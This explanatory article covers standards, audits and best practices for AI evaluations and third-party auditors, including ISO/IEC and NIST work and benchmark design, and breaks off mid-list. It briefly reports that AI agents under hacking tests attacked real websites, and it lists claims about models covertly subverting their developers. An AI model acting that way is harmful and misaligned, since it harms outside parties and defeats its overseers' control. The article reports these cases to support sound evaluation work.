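# Standards and best practices for AI evaluations and third-party auditors

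## What is the difference between an evaluation, an audit and a standard?

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of tasks, with a way of scoring the results, used to answer a stated question about the model, such as whether it can find flaws in software. If the tasks and the scoring rule stay fixed so that others can reuse them, the evaluation is also a benchmark. In an audit, an independent party checks whether claims or practices meet stated criteria and reaches a conclusion. A standard is an agreed document that sets requirements or recommendations. It can give testers a method and auditors their criteria. Everyday usage blurs the three terms. For example, Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes evaluators as people who "audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them", which combines testing, auditing and working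 for the developer.

The confusion became a practical problem in 2026. Developers of frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) were already using test results to decide whether to release a model, postpone it or add safeguards, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). During the year, AI agents being tested for hacking skill attacked real business and government websites. The heads of leading companies then promised to let outsiders evaluate their models, and six companies repeated the promise in an accord at the White House on 29 September. There were no uniform rules for any of this. In November OpenAI named four organisations as "embedded assessors", outsiders who work within the company, and its spokesperson conceded that no standards for such work existed, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces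 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### One claim, from test to accreditation

Suppose a developer states that its new model cannot meaningfully help a novice attack a computer network. Before anyone can test this claim, they have to decide what almost every word in it means. A novice may be a teenager with no training or a programmer who has never tried to break into anything. The network may be an undefended practice system or a copy of a bank's. Help has to be measured against a baseline, usually what the same person could do with a search engine, and "meaningfully" needs a number. The claim could also be true either because the model lacks the skill or because it has the skill but refuses to use it. Testing the model only with its safeguards switched on will not show which, and a model that has the skill could help an attacker who finds a way around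 the safeguards.

Biosecurity researchers have run tests of this type. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared four groups on computer-based biology tasks: experts, novices without AI, novices with access to several AI models, and the models on their own. The gap between the two groups of novices is the "uplift", or how much the AI adds to their performance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists 57 novices and a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for this design. It also lists two studies that found no significant uplift. One was a randomised exercise in which 15 teams worked with either the web alone or the web and a language model, and the other was a three-armed trial of 30 experts by the developer Anthropic. A developer could cite any of these designs to support a claim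 about "meaningful help". But a trial of experts is weak evidence about novices, and a trial with only 15 teams could miss a real effect.

When the developer runs the trial itself, it performs a first-party check. The term comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose joint vocabulary for such checks, ISO/IEC 17000 (2020), sorts them by who performs them and in whose interest. Much testing of frontier models is still first-party, as Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Self-interest is not the only limit on such testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model into every possible environment, so the company's researchers rely on proxies. The developer has learned from its trial that these novices, with this much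 time and this version of the model, did no better than the others, which is not enough to establish that the model cannot help novices.

If the developer lets an outside organisation run its own test, the outsiders may think of attacks that the developer's staff did not, and they may know more about networks. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. For the network claim, a test that late misses whatever the model could do while only the developer's staff were using it.

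ISO/IEC define a third-party check as one done by a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. If the developer hires a consultant and controls the work, the check is still first-party. A bank that tests a model before buying it performs a second-party check, because it has a user's interest, and ISO/IEC put regulators that protect consumers in the same class. People who work on AI usually apply the term "third-party" more loosely, to any organisation other than the developer or its customer. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with contributors from more than twenty organisations, cites tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes as evidence of what third-party assessment can achieve, although a public body that tests on behalf of citizens is fairly close to ISO/IEC's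 second-party class.

In this vocabulary, independence means freedom from another organisation's control, and impartiality means objectivity about the outcome. An evaluator can be independent of the developer and still have reason to prefer a mild report. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want companies to let them back in.

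The outsiders have still produced only a test result. Even if it agrees with the developer's, nobody has examined the developer's published claim, which is where an auditor starts. ISO/IEC defines an audit as obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets requirements specified beforehand. For the network claim, the requirements might be that the developer tested the same version that customers use, that the participants met a written definition of a novice, that the report covers every run, and that the uplift stayed below a threshold fixed in advance. The auditor would read the logs, question staff and perhaps repeat part of the trial. She might find that every score is correct but the claim is unsupported, because the novices had only twenty minutes with the model.

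The auditor can also confirm some parts of the claim more firmly than others. ISO/IEC use "verification" for confirming that a claim about past events or existing results is true, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. The auditor can verify that novices with the model did no better in the trial than novices without it. She can at most validate the broader claim that the model cannot help a novice, because it covers all future users and methods they have not yet invented.

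In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research argued that embedded evaluators should set out to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. OpenAI has since agreed to let Apollo examine four claims, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. All four concern "subversion", a model's covert work against its developer's intentions: that training did not encourage it, that strong evaluations and deliberate provocation do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim is about the past, so logs can provide much of the evidence needed to check it, while the fourth is a forecast. An audit in the ISO/IEC sense would start with settled criteria for what counts as a "strong" evaluation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers both to verify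 claims and to evaluate practices against relevant standards, and they acknowledge that this presupposes a meaningful set of standards.

A successful check can end in a written statement. ISO/IEC call this a declaration when the developer makes it about its own product. A safety claim in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, is close to a declaration. Certification is a statement by a third party that gives the people who rely on it assurance, meaning justified confidence, but ISO/IEC add that it does not in itself give them a legal guarantee.

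Those people must now trust the certifier, and accreditation gives them a basis for that trust. An authoritative body examines the certifier, inspector or laboratory and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. The accreditor does not test the model. Accreditation for one activity does not cover others, since a firm that reviews company procedures well may not know how to judge a hacking trial. For audits of frontier developers, accreditation was still a proposal in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues called for an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) still listed who licenses the auditors, and who pays them, among the questions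 for the next Congress.

### Four kinds of standard

Each link in this chain can have its own standard, so a claim that a developer or an auditor "meets the standard" is of little use unless the reader knows which kind of standard is meant.

| Kind of standard | What it governs | What someone could check about the network claim |
|---|---|---|
| Test method | How to run a test and report it | Whether the developer ran the novice trial as prescribed, in a form that another laboratory could repeat |
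| Management system | How an organisation runs itself | Whether the developer has a procedure for assessing hacking risk, and records that staff followed it |
| Certifiers and inspectors | The competence and conduct of the checking body | Whether the certifier has people who understand AI, and applies the same process to every client |
| Professional assurance work | How a practitioner carries out one engagement | Whether the auditor disclosed business ties, gathered enough evidence and reported what she left out |

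Management-system standards are well established for AI. ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO (2023) describes as the first such standard for AI, sets requirements for policies, objectives and processes, with a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. ISO describes it as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A developer could therefore hold a valid 42001 certificate even if nobody had tested the network claim.

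ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the rules for certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and is intended for both those bodies and the accreditation bodies that assess them (ISO, 2025). IEC (2025) classes the certification as a third-party activity, as ISO/IEC 17000 defines the term, so a consultant under the developer's control cannot do it. The company, the certifier and the accreditor therefore all have written rules to follow, but the resulting certificate is about the company's management system.

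Professional standards come from accounting. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) developed SOC 2, an examination of a service company's controls over areas such as security. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that the institute now offers SOC 2 together with a certification by the AI Underwriting Company that includes technical tests of AI agents, with new tests each quarter. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules for assessors, but her main example holds up regardless. In it, a firm helps design a developer's safety controls, later tests them within a narrow scope, and issues a favourable report. Even if every test were flawless, a professional rule on conflicts of interest would expose the problem, while a test-method standard would not.

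The network claim itself depends most on a test method. ISO/IEC (2021), in their drafting rules for standards, tell committees to write a separate document for any test method likely to apply to two or more types of product, and to state requirements in terms of performance where possible. For example, requiring a table to have "four wooden legs" prescribes a design, while requiring it to withstand a defined test of stability and strength prescribes performance and leaves the design to the carpenter. Committees may include only requirements that can be verified objectively, which rules out phrases like "sufficiently strong". If no known test can confirm a product's reliability in a reasonably short time, a committee may not specify that reliability or accept a manufacturer's guarantee as a substitute.

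Under those rules, a committee that wanted to prohibit a model from meaningfully helping novices would have to describe a trial and state the maximum margin by which novices with the model may outscore novices without it. The trial must exist before the committee can write that requirement. A management-system standard doesn't need such a trial, because an auditor can inspect a procedure whether or not it measures anything well.

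### "Shall", "should" and the law

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. ISO/IEC define a requirement as a set of objectively verifiable criteria that must be met without deviation to claim conformity. A recommendation identifies one option as particularly suitable without ruling out others. For example, a standard for novice trials might say, "The developer shall report every run and should recruit at least fifty participants." A developer that hid three runs would fail the audit, but one that reported every run and recruited only eight people would pass, and the auditor could only note the small sample.

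Verbs such as "shall" don't bind anyone by themselves. A "shall" applies to those who claim to follow the document, and ISO/IEC state that an obligation to follow it has to come from elsewhere, such as a law or contract that refers to it. The same sentence therefore carries different weight in guidance, in a consensus standard and in a standard that a law refers to.

Any organisation can publish guidance. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, issued an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which companies can ignore without breaking any rule. The letter first asks companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent", which, like the network claim, an outsider could not check. It then sets minimum conditions that an outsider could check: evaluators must not be owned or governed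 by frontier AI companies, have other significant business with them, or receive payment that depends on the findings.

ISO and IEC define a standard as a document for common and repeated use that is based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. If a subject is still under technical development, or there is not enough support for a standard, they can publish a Technical Specification instead, which may contain requirements. Their Technical Reports cannot contain requirements or even recommendations, so an ISO/IEC document does not necessarily give an auditor anything to check.

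Once a law or contract requires conformity with a standard, failing to meet one of the standard's "shall" requirements can breach that law or contract. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, warned that even non-binding content can count against a company. After a claim for damages, judges and contract partners may decide that the company knew of this content and should have followed it. They advised committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and, if it is not, to consider leaving it out.

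## Which bodies write the rules for AI evaluation, and how?

SC 42, a subcommittee that ISO and IEC created in 2017, is usually the recognised body that approves AI standards. National standards bodies vote on each of its documents. The European Union relies on a separate committee, whose standards can gain legal effect. Government institutes and the AI developers' association publish non-binding guidance outside this system, and they work much faster.

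### SC 42 and its testing documents

The members of SC 42 are countries, each represented by its national standards body. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the secretariat, according to ISO. ISO reported in December 2020 that the committee had 31 participating members and had published six standards. By April 2026, iTeh's online catalogue, *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, listed 45 standards.

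The most important documents for evaluation are the 42119 series on testing and Technical Specification (TS) 25058 on the quality of AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) adapts general software-testing standards to AI. Testers list a system's risks and then choose tests to match, such as checking whether the data are labelled correctly, measuring how robust the model is, or testing the finished product as a whole. This process would help a developer plan and document its tests of a model's hacking skill. But the table of contents has no entry for trials with human participants, so a developer that wants to know how much its model helps novices must design that trial itself.

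Part 3 covers methods that complement testing, such as mathematical proof and simulation. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Work on Part 7 began in April 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. Part 8 covers chatbots and other systems that turn a text prompt into text. Singapore proposed it, and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind for generative AI. However, its title limits it to text-to-text systems, and an AI agent that runs commands on a computer doesn't obviously qualify.

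| Document | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing | Published in November 2025 |
| TS 42119-3 | Proof, simulation and other analysis | ISO/IEC returned the final draft to the committee in October 2025; ISO/IEC have a second final draft dated 2026 |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Approved project; DIN still listed it as such in August 2026 |
| TS 42119-8 | Generative text-to-text systems | Approved project in June 2026; ISO/IEC noted that a working group had prepared a draft |
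| TS 25058 | Quality evaluation | Published in January 2024; ISO/IEC listed a second edition as an approved project in June 2026 |

An approved project is one that the member countries have agreed to start. They have not yet voted on its text.

TS 25058 has been published but may give an auditor little specific guidance. ISO/IEC's early description of what appears to be the same project, under a different number, says the text gives no exact metrics or thresholds because these vary from system to system. Two evaluators could therefore both follow the guidance, use different measures and disagree about whether a system is good enough. The second edition is supposed to add a set of quality measures. It also drops "TS" from its number, which suggests the committee is aiming for a full International Standard.

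### One document's route through ISO

A project starts with a proposal, and the national bodies normally have 12 weeks to vote on it. According to BIS, the Indian standards body, registered experts write a working draft if a majority agrees. The draft then goes to all member countries for comment, and a national "mirror committee" prepares each country's position. A full International Standard normally goes through two further votes, each requiring approval by at least 75% of the members voting (ISO, 2026). A Technical Specification has a single vote on the final draft.

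Part 2 of the testing series took about three years and eight months to produce. ISO/IEC registered the project on 21 February 2022 as TS 29119-11 and later changed the number to 42119-2. The two are almost certainly the same project, because ISO/IEC's catalogue described them in identical words before publication. National bodies voted on the final draft from 9 June to 4 August 2025, according to ISO/IEC, and the document was published on 3 November. Experts and national committees spent more than three years writing, commenting and revising before the final vote and publication, which took less than five months.

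This pace is normal for ISO, which usually estimates about three years for a standard. The first edition of TS 25058 seems to have taken about two years and eight months. Disagreement adds to the time. For example, members voted on the final draft of part 3 between July and September 2025, and the draft went back to the committee in October.

OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months after work on part 2 began, GPT-4 in March 2023, and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three days after the vote on the final draft closed. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 while ISO was still preparing part 2 for publication. If part 7 takes as long as part 2 did, the guidance on red teaming will appear around the end of 2028.

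### Europe: standards with legal effect

The European counterparts of ISO and IEC are CEN and CENELEC, and their joint committee on AI is JTC 21. Its documents can become "harmonised standards" under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission first asks for a standard on particular legal requirements. JTC 21 writes the text and the national bodies vote on it. If the Commission then finds that the text covers the requirements, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

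Once a standard's reference is published in the Official Journal, Article 40 of the Act gives companies that follow the standard a presumption of conformity. Authorities assume that these companies meet the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to demonstrate by other means that its system complies. Following an ISO/IEC document on testing does not give a company this presumption, because the presumption depends on the reference in the Official Journal.

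The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took the unusual step of letting the committee publish delayed standards after a successful first vote, without a final one. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Skipping the final vote saves some months, but it also removes national bodies' last chance to reject a text that has changed since they first voted.

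The delay matters less for frontier models. The 2023 request covered standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not for general-purpose models. Until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, the Act lets their developers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

### The American route: NIST and its zero drafts

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency that works on measurement, cannot issue an ISO standard, but it can write the first text of one. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project for such texts, which it calls "zero drafts". NIST collects suggestions from anyone, writes as complete a draft as it can, and gives it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft as a new project and SC 42 accepts it,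 the normal procedure begins, and from then on NIST has no more influence than any other contributor.

One of the two pilot topics is testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines the future standard, and the agency invited comments on the outline until 12 September 2025. The standard would define the main terms, explain what each activity requires, and help organisations choose tests that suit their objectives. Appendices would contain worked examples and a survey of current methods. NIST does not want to prescribe particular methods because it considers the field too unsettled.

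The outline's definitions would be useful on their own. Evaluation is the general term, and testing is evaluation by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specifications, and validation means checking whether it suits its intended use. These meanings come from ISO's standard on quality management and differ from those in ISO/IEC 17000. If a developer writes that outsiders have "verified" its model, they may have checked that the model meets a specification or, in the ISO/IEC 17000 sense, confirmed a statement about something that has already happened, such as the result of a trial. Customers need to know which is meant, and at present they cannot tell from the word alone.

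NIST also wants the standard to state plainly what tests can't do. Evaluators often can't test a large model part by part, as engineers do with other complex products. Results are usually probabilities, and they go out of date when the system or its surroundings change. Some properties can't be tested rigorously enough for a high-assurance audit. If SC 42 kept these passages, an auditor could cite them when a client asks for more certainty than the tests support.

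A zero draft could shorten the early stage of the process, since the experts would start with a text to revise. The rounds of comments and the vote would still follow.

NIST also publishes its own guidelines, which don't need any committee's approval. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. It also says that NIST doesn't plan to publish the comments, whereas comments on the zero draft become part of the public record. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to see who asked for which change to AI 800-2.

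In July 2026 NIST added a testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Owners of unpublished datasets submit them with a meaningful task, developers submit their models, and NIST provides common metrics and scoring in an isolated environment. Developers don't see the "blind" data in advance, so they cannot train a model on the answers. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, the first tests were to begin in August, with image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks would not show whether a model can help an attacker. AITE is not a standard, but it does practical work that a written rule can't do alone, such as keeping the test data secret and running every model under the same conditions.

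### Governments' institutes and the developers' forum

Governments also cooperate on evaluation outside ISO. In November 2024 they founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The new name reflects a narrower purpose. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that the Network has refocused on the science behind evaluation.

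The Network works by agreement among experts. At a meeting in San Diego in 2025, members listed shared principles, such as stating the purpose of an evaluation before running it, and open questions, such as how flexible a template for test reports should be. The United Kingdom, as coordinator for 2026, then led the work of turning the agreed points into detailed advice. Individual members took up some of the open questions. For example, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute wrote about what evaluators should disclose and France's about what to do first when resources are limited.

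The Network finished its first best-practice document for third-party evaluators in July 2026, in time for a meeting in Seoul. The document builds on AI 800-2, whose first draft was less than six months old. That American draft became the basis of international guidance much faster than SC 42 produced part 2.

The members worked this quickly partly because they chose a narrow subject. The guidance covers automated tests that already exist, according to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). It leaves out the design of new tests, the interpretation of results, red teaming, tests of AI agents and studies of how much a model helps people. It therefore doesn't cover a trial with novices or the tests of hacking skill during which agents attacked real websites in 2026. The Network plans further documents, with particular attention to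 agents.

Developers coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes technical reports that describe what its member companies agree on, including one on assessing dangerous capabilities and one on third-party assessments. It also tries to influence public standards. In its comments on the zero draft, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked NIST for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models. Testers of a program that detects pneumonia in X-rays know roughly what can go wrong because its range of inputs and outputs is narrow, but nobody can list in advance everything that a general-purpose model might be able to do. The Forum wanted this guidance to go to SC 42 with the rest of the draft.

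The evaluators' own group, the AI Evaluator Forum, has issued a standard called AEF-1 on the conditions under which its members work.

### Objections to the process

Critics often complain that standards committees are too slow for AI, and the history of part 2 supports them. NIST responds by standardising what changes slowly. For example, a definition of validation and a duty to record how a test was run both still apply when a developer releases a new model. This answers the complaint well for terms and procedures, but the complaint still holds for test methods, which NIST leaves out of the main text because they change too fast.

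The way ISO/IEC documents cite each other offers a partial solution. If a standard cites another document without a date, the latest edition applies automatically, so a general standard that is slow to change could cite a method that experts update every few months. However, NIST's outline limits such references to existing ISO documents, so the standard could not use them to require testers to follow AI 800-2 or the Network's advice. Until SC 42 has a suitable method of its own, the faster guidance will remain optional.

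Another objection is that the companies being tested help to write the rules. CAISI acknowledges that AI 800-2 reflects its work with leading American AI organisations. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, asked NIST in its comments to explain "marginal risk", which is the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. The idea is reasonable, since a model that only repeats what is in any library textbook has not made an attack easier. But the Forum's comparison includes other available applications as well as tools without AI. If those applications include rival models, each company could claim that its new model adds little risk, even if it helps novices a great deal, because rival models released a month earlier helped them almost as much.

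The companies' defenders can reply that the companies know these systems best and that not all their requests are self-serving. The Forum, for example, also asked for tests of biological risk to involve scientists with laboratory experience, which makes testing more expensive. In SC 42, company employees may help write a draft, but countries vote on it. The vote can block a text that most countries dislike, but it is less likely to catch a convenient definition in a first draft, which can survive if nobody else in the room has the expertise to question it. A standard that uses marginal risk should therefore name the tools in the comparison and specify the date on which they were available.

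Civil-society groups object that the people affected by AI systems have too little influence on what testers measure. In March 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations sent NIST a letter about its draft guidance, AI 800-2. NFHA had used the draft to test whether several language models steered buyers by race when recommending houses. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) concludes that the most important decisions came at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. Without explicit guidance on civil rights, a well-run test can miss discrimination altogether. The groups asked NIST to recommend tests for unequal treatment and outcomes in fields such as housing, lending and employment, and to involve legal and compliance staff as well as engineers.

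NIST could answer some of this by pointing to the document's purpose. AI 800-2 is about automated benchmarks, and NIST says that these can't meet every objective and that it expects to write about other types of evaluation. This is a fair reply to the groups' request for monitoring after a system is in use. It is a weaker reply to their main point, because they want civil rights included in the objectives of a test, and AI 800-2 does give advice on defining those objectives.

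SC 42 has formal links with outside groups. ISO lists Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation among its liaison organisations, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law can take part at working-group level. SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, also holds workshops with speakers from research, industry and oversight, and reports that several new projects have come out of them. But liaison organisations cannot vote. To change the text of a standard, a group needs someone who can follow the drafting for three years or more, and many of the organisations that signed the letter to NIST work mainly on other subjects, such as mental health law or consumer debt.

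## What must a standard say about how a test is designed and run?

The two most developed texts on running an ordinary benchmark test are NIST's draft AI 800-2 and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In both, evaluators decide what they want to know, then choose a benchmark, fix a procedure, run it and look for errors. NIST's draft then covers how to analyze and report the results.

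The Network built its document on the draft, so the similarity between them is only weak evidence that the steps are right. NIST (2026) noted in February that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of its own centre's efforts. Each step therefore has to be judged by the reason behind it. Nearly every instruction in the Network's document is also worded as a "should", so an auditor could not yet fail an evaluator for ignoring one.

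To illustrate the steps, suppose an outside evaluator wants to measure how well a new model finds flaws in software, as part of testing the claim that the model can't help a novice attack a network. She has found a public benchmark of 100 short programs, each with one flaw that the model has to identify.

### Deciding what to measure

An evaluator's first task is to write down why she is running the test. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the NIST draft asks for both the intended use of the measurements and the capability being measured. The intended use affects later choices about the test. A software company checking its own code cares about the model's usual performance and how many of the flaws it reports are real. A government worried about attackers cares about the most the model can do for someone who works hard at it. Both could use the same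 benchmark, but with different prompts, settings and scoring.

The evaluator has to choose her objective before the test, since otherwise she can pick one that suits the results. Researchers in other fields guard against this by preregistration, which means agreeing on the approach and objectives before collecting data. The Network calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations too, and describes it as approving the planned experiments and a draft of the report before anyone sets up the model for testing. But it says this only in the glossary and doesn't include preregistration in any of its steps. This is a pity, because a dated plan is one of the easiest things for an auditor to check.

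Next she defines the measurement construct, the ability that the test is meant to measure. The Network wants a precise working definition and a statement of what that definition leaves out, and it wants any components measured separately. "Finding software flaws" may include reading code, recognising a known type of mistake and describing it in a prescribed format. If the model does the first two well but gets the format wrong, a single score will make it look bad at security.

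*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a paper on the validity of AI evaluations, asks evaluators to decide whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct, and then to state the claim explicitly. A criterion is something they can observe directly, such as the share of known flaws that a model finds in one company's code. A construct is an abstract ability, such as security reasoning. The company can compare a claim about the criterion with what happens when it uses the model. A claim about security reasoning needs an argument that connects the test's tasks to the ability, because nobody can observe the ability directly.

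The Network says that argument should explain why the tasks matter in the real world, why the metrics fit the definition, how the benchmark compares with others for the same ability, and where it falls short. The comparison is useful because two benchmarks that supposedly measure the same skill may rank the same models in opposite orders, in which case at least one of them is measuring something else. An auditor can easily confirm that an evaluator wrote such an argument, but has to know the subject to judge whether it is any good.

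### Choosing a benchmark

The Network expects most outside evaluators to start by surveying public benchmarks, many of which come with free testing software such as Inspect and Moonshot. For each candidate, they should read the test items where possible and record what the benchmark is claimed to measure, how far that claim holds up, and whether it measures the construct directly or only something related to it. A multiple-choice quiz on security terms would be an indirect measure of skill at finding flaws. The 100 programs are more direct, although real software is much longer.

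A test's difficulty has to suit the models. If every leading model scores between 96% and 98%, the benchmark is "saturated" and no longer separates them. A benchmark on which they all score close to zero is equally useless for comparison. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, seems to be in the useful range for now. Scale AI developed it with NIST's AI centre, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and that the best reached about 67%.

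A percentage score alone doesn't show whether performance is strong. A score of 10% may be remarkable if most specialists can't solve the problems, but dismal if students can. The Network therefore recommends a baseline, such as human experts' score on the same items, when a test is meant to compare AI with another way of doing the work. The baseline also needs enough people to be statistically sound.

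The quality of a test depends partly on how varied its items are. Suppose a test asks a model to find the flaw in each of 100 programs. If one programmer wrote them all and tended to put the flaw in the last function, a model could do well by learning that habit. Using more items also makes the result more precise, and evaluators can estimate in advance how many they need.

Contamination can also raise a model's score. If the training data included the benchmark, the model may have memorized the answers, and even familiarity with the format can help. Keeping the questions or the answers private reduces the risk, but outsiders can't judge a test they can't see. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* suggests publishing some of the items and hiding the rest, so that experts can examine the kind of question and developers can't train on the whole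 set. Even hidden items can be exposed when an evaluator tests a model on a company's servers, because the company receives the questions, so the evaluator needs to know how long the company keeps them.

The evaluator also has to decide whether automatic scoring suits her question. According to Smith, the NIST draft says automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well when they are subjective or involve people. The Network warns that automating can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. For example, the government may have wanted to know whether the model's explanation of a flaw would help someone exploit it, but a program can more easily check whether the model named the right type of flaw.

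### The same conditions, or the best conditions for each model?

The protocol is the full set of procedures for the test, including which items to use, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its output. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists comparability, external validity (whether the results hold in real use), cost control and performance optimisation as the draft's design principles. Comparability and performance optimisation often conflict.

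Suppose the evaluator gives two models the same prompt. Model A is credited with finding 60 of the 100 flaws and model B with 45. When she reads B's answers, she sees that it often found the flaw but reported it in the wrong place, so the scoring program missed it. B's score rises to 62 with a prompt that suits it. The first comparison is fair in that both models received the same instructions, but it is weak evidence of which model is better at finding flaws.

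The Network deals with this by separating how models produce answers from how evaluators grade them. Evaluators should always use the same grading criteria and the same graders, because otherwise a difference in scores may only reflect a difference in strictness. How far to standardise the prompts and settings depends on the objective. A company that will put whichever model it buys into an existing product, with a prompt it can't change, should test both models with that prompt. A government that wants to know the most an attacker could get out of each model should look for the best prompt for each.

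Tuning the prompt separately for each model is sensible, but it leaves room for abuse. An evaluator can spend a week improving one model's prompt and an hour on its rival's, then describe both scores as the best the models can do. A standard could address this by requiring equal effort, such as the same number of prompt revisions and the same amount of computing for each model. Or it could require evaluators to report results with both shared and separately tuned prompts whenever the two comparisons lead to different conclusions. An auditor could use the logs to check compliance with either rule.

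Prompts deserve this much attention because small differences in wording can change scores a lot, as the Frontier Model Forum also notes in recommending several kinds of prompt for each task. Other settings matter too:

- Evaluators can adjust how randomly a model picks its words, a setting known as temperature. Some variation remains even at zero, for example because of the way a provider processes requests in batches.
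- More "reasoning effort", the amount of working-out a model does before it answers, generally improves the result and costs more.
- The company that runs the model may shorten the text it can take in, or store its numbers at lower precision to save money. Two providers can therefore sell what is nominally the same model with materially different abilities.
- Safeguards may be on or off. The Network wants evaluators to record and justify the choice, and to describe any attempt to get around them.

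The evaluator also has to decide how to turn repeated attempts into one score, for example when the model gives the right answer on one of the programs once in five attempts and the same wrong answer the other four times.

| Scoring rule | Score for this program | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean across attempts | 0.2 | How often does a single attempt succeed? |
| Most common answer | 0 | Is the answer the model usually gives correct? |
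| pass@5 (at least one success in five) | 1 | Can the model succeed if someone lets it keep trying? |

Pass@5 is the relevant rule for an attacker who can easily tell whether an attempt has worked, while the mean is more relevant to a customer who will read only one answer. The Network leaves the choice to evaluators and asks them to name both the metric and the method of combining attempts.

### Elicitation and the untouched items

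Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the model shows the ability that the test is meant to measure. Without it, an evaluator may mistake a badly worded prompt or a needless refusal for a lack of skill. But she can also overdo it by adapting the prompt so closely to the test items that the score no longer predicts how the model will do on other items.

Suppose she tries ten wordings of her prompt on all 100 programs and reports the highest score. Suppose also that the model has a 50% chance of finding each flaw whichever wording she uses. The ten scores will still vary by luck, perhaps 46% with one wording and 53% with another. If the runs are independent, the highest score will average about 58%. She would then overstate the model's success rate by about eight points, even though every number in her report is accurate. With only 25 programs, the highest score would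 average about 65%. The inflation is usually smaller in real tests, because some programs are easy and others hard under any wording, but choosing the highest score still inflates the result.

The remedy is to tune on some items and report the score on others. The Network counts the failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends dividing the items into three sets with no overlap. As a starting point, it suggests:

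- an exploratory set of two to five items, for trying things out by hand and seeing how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings;
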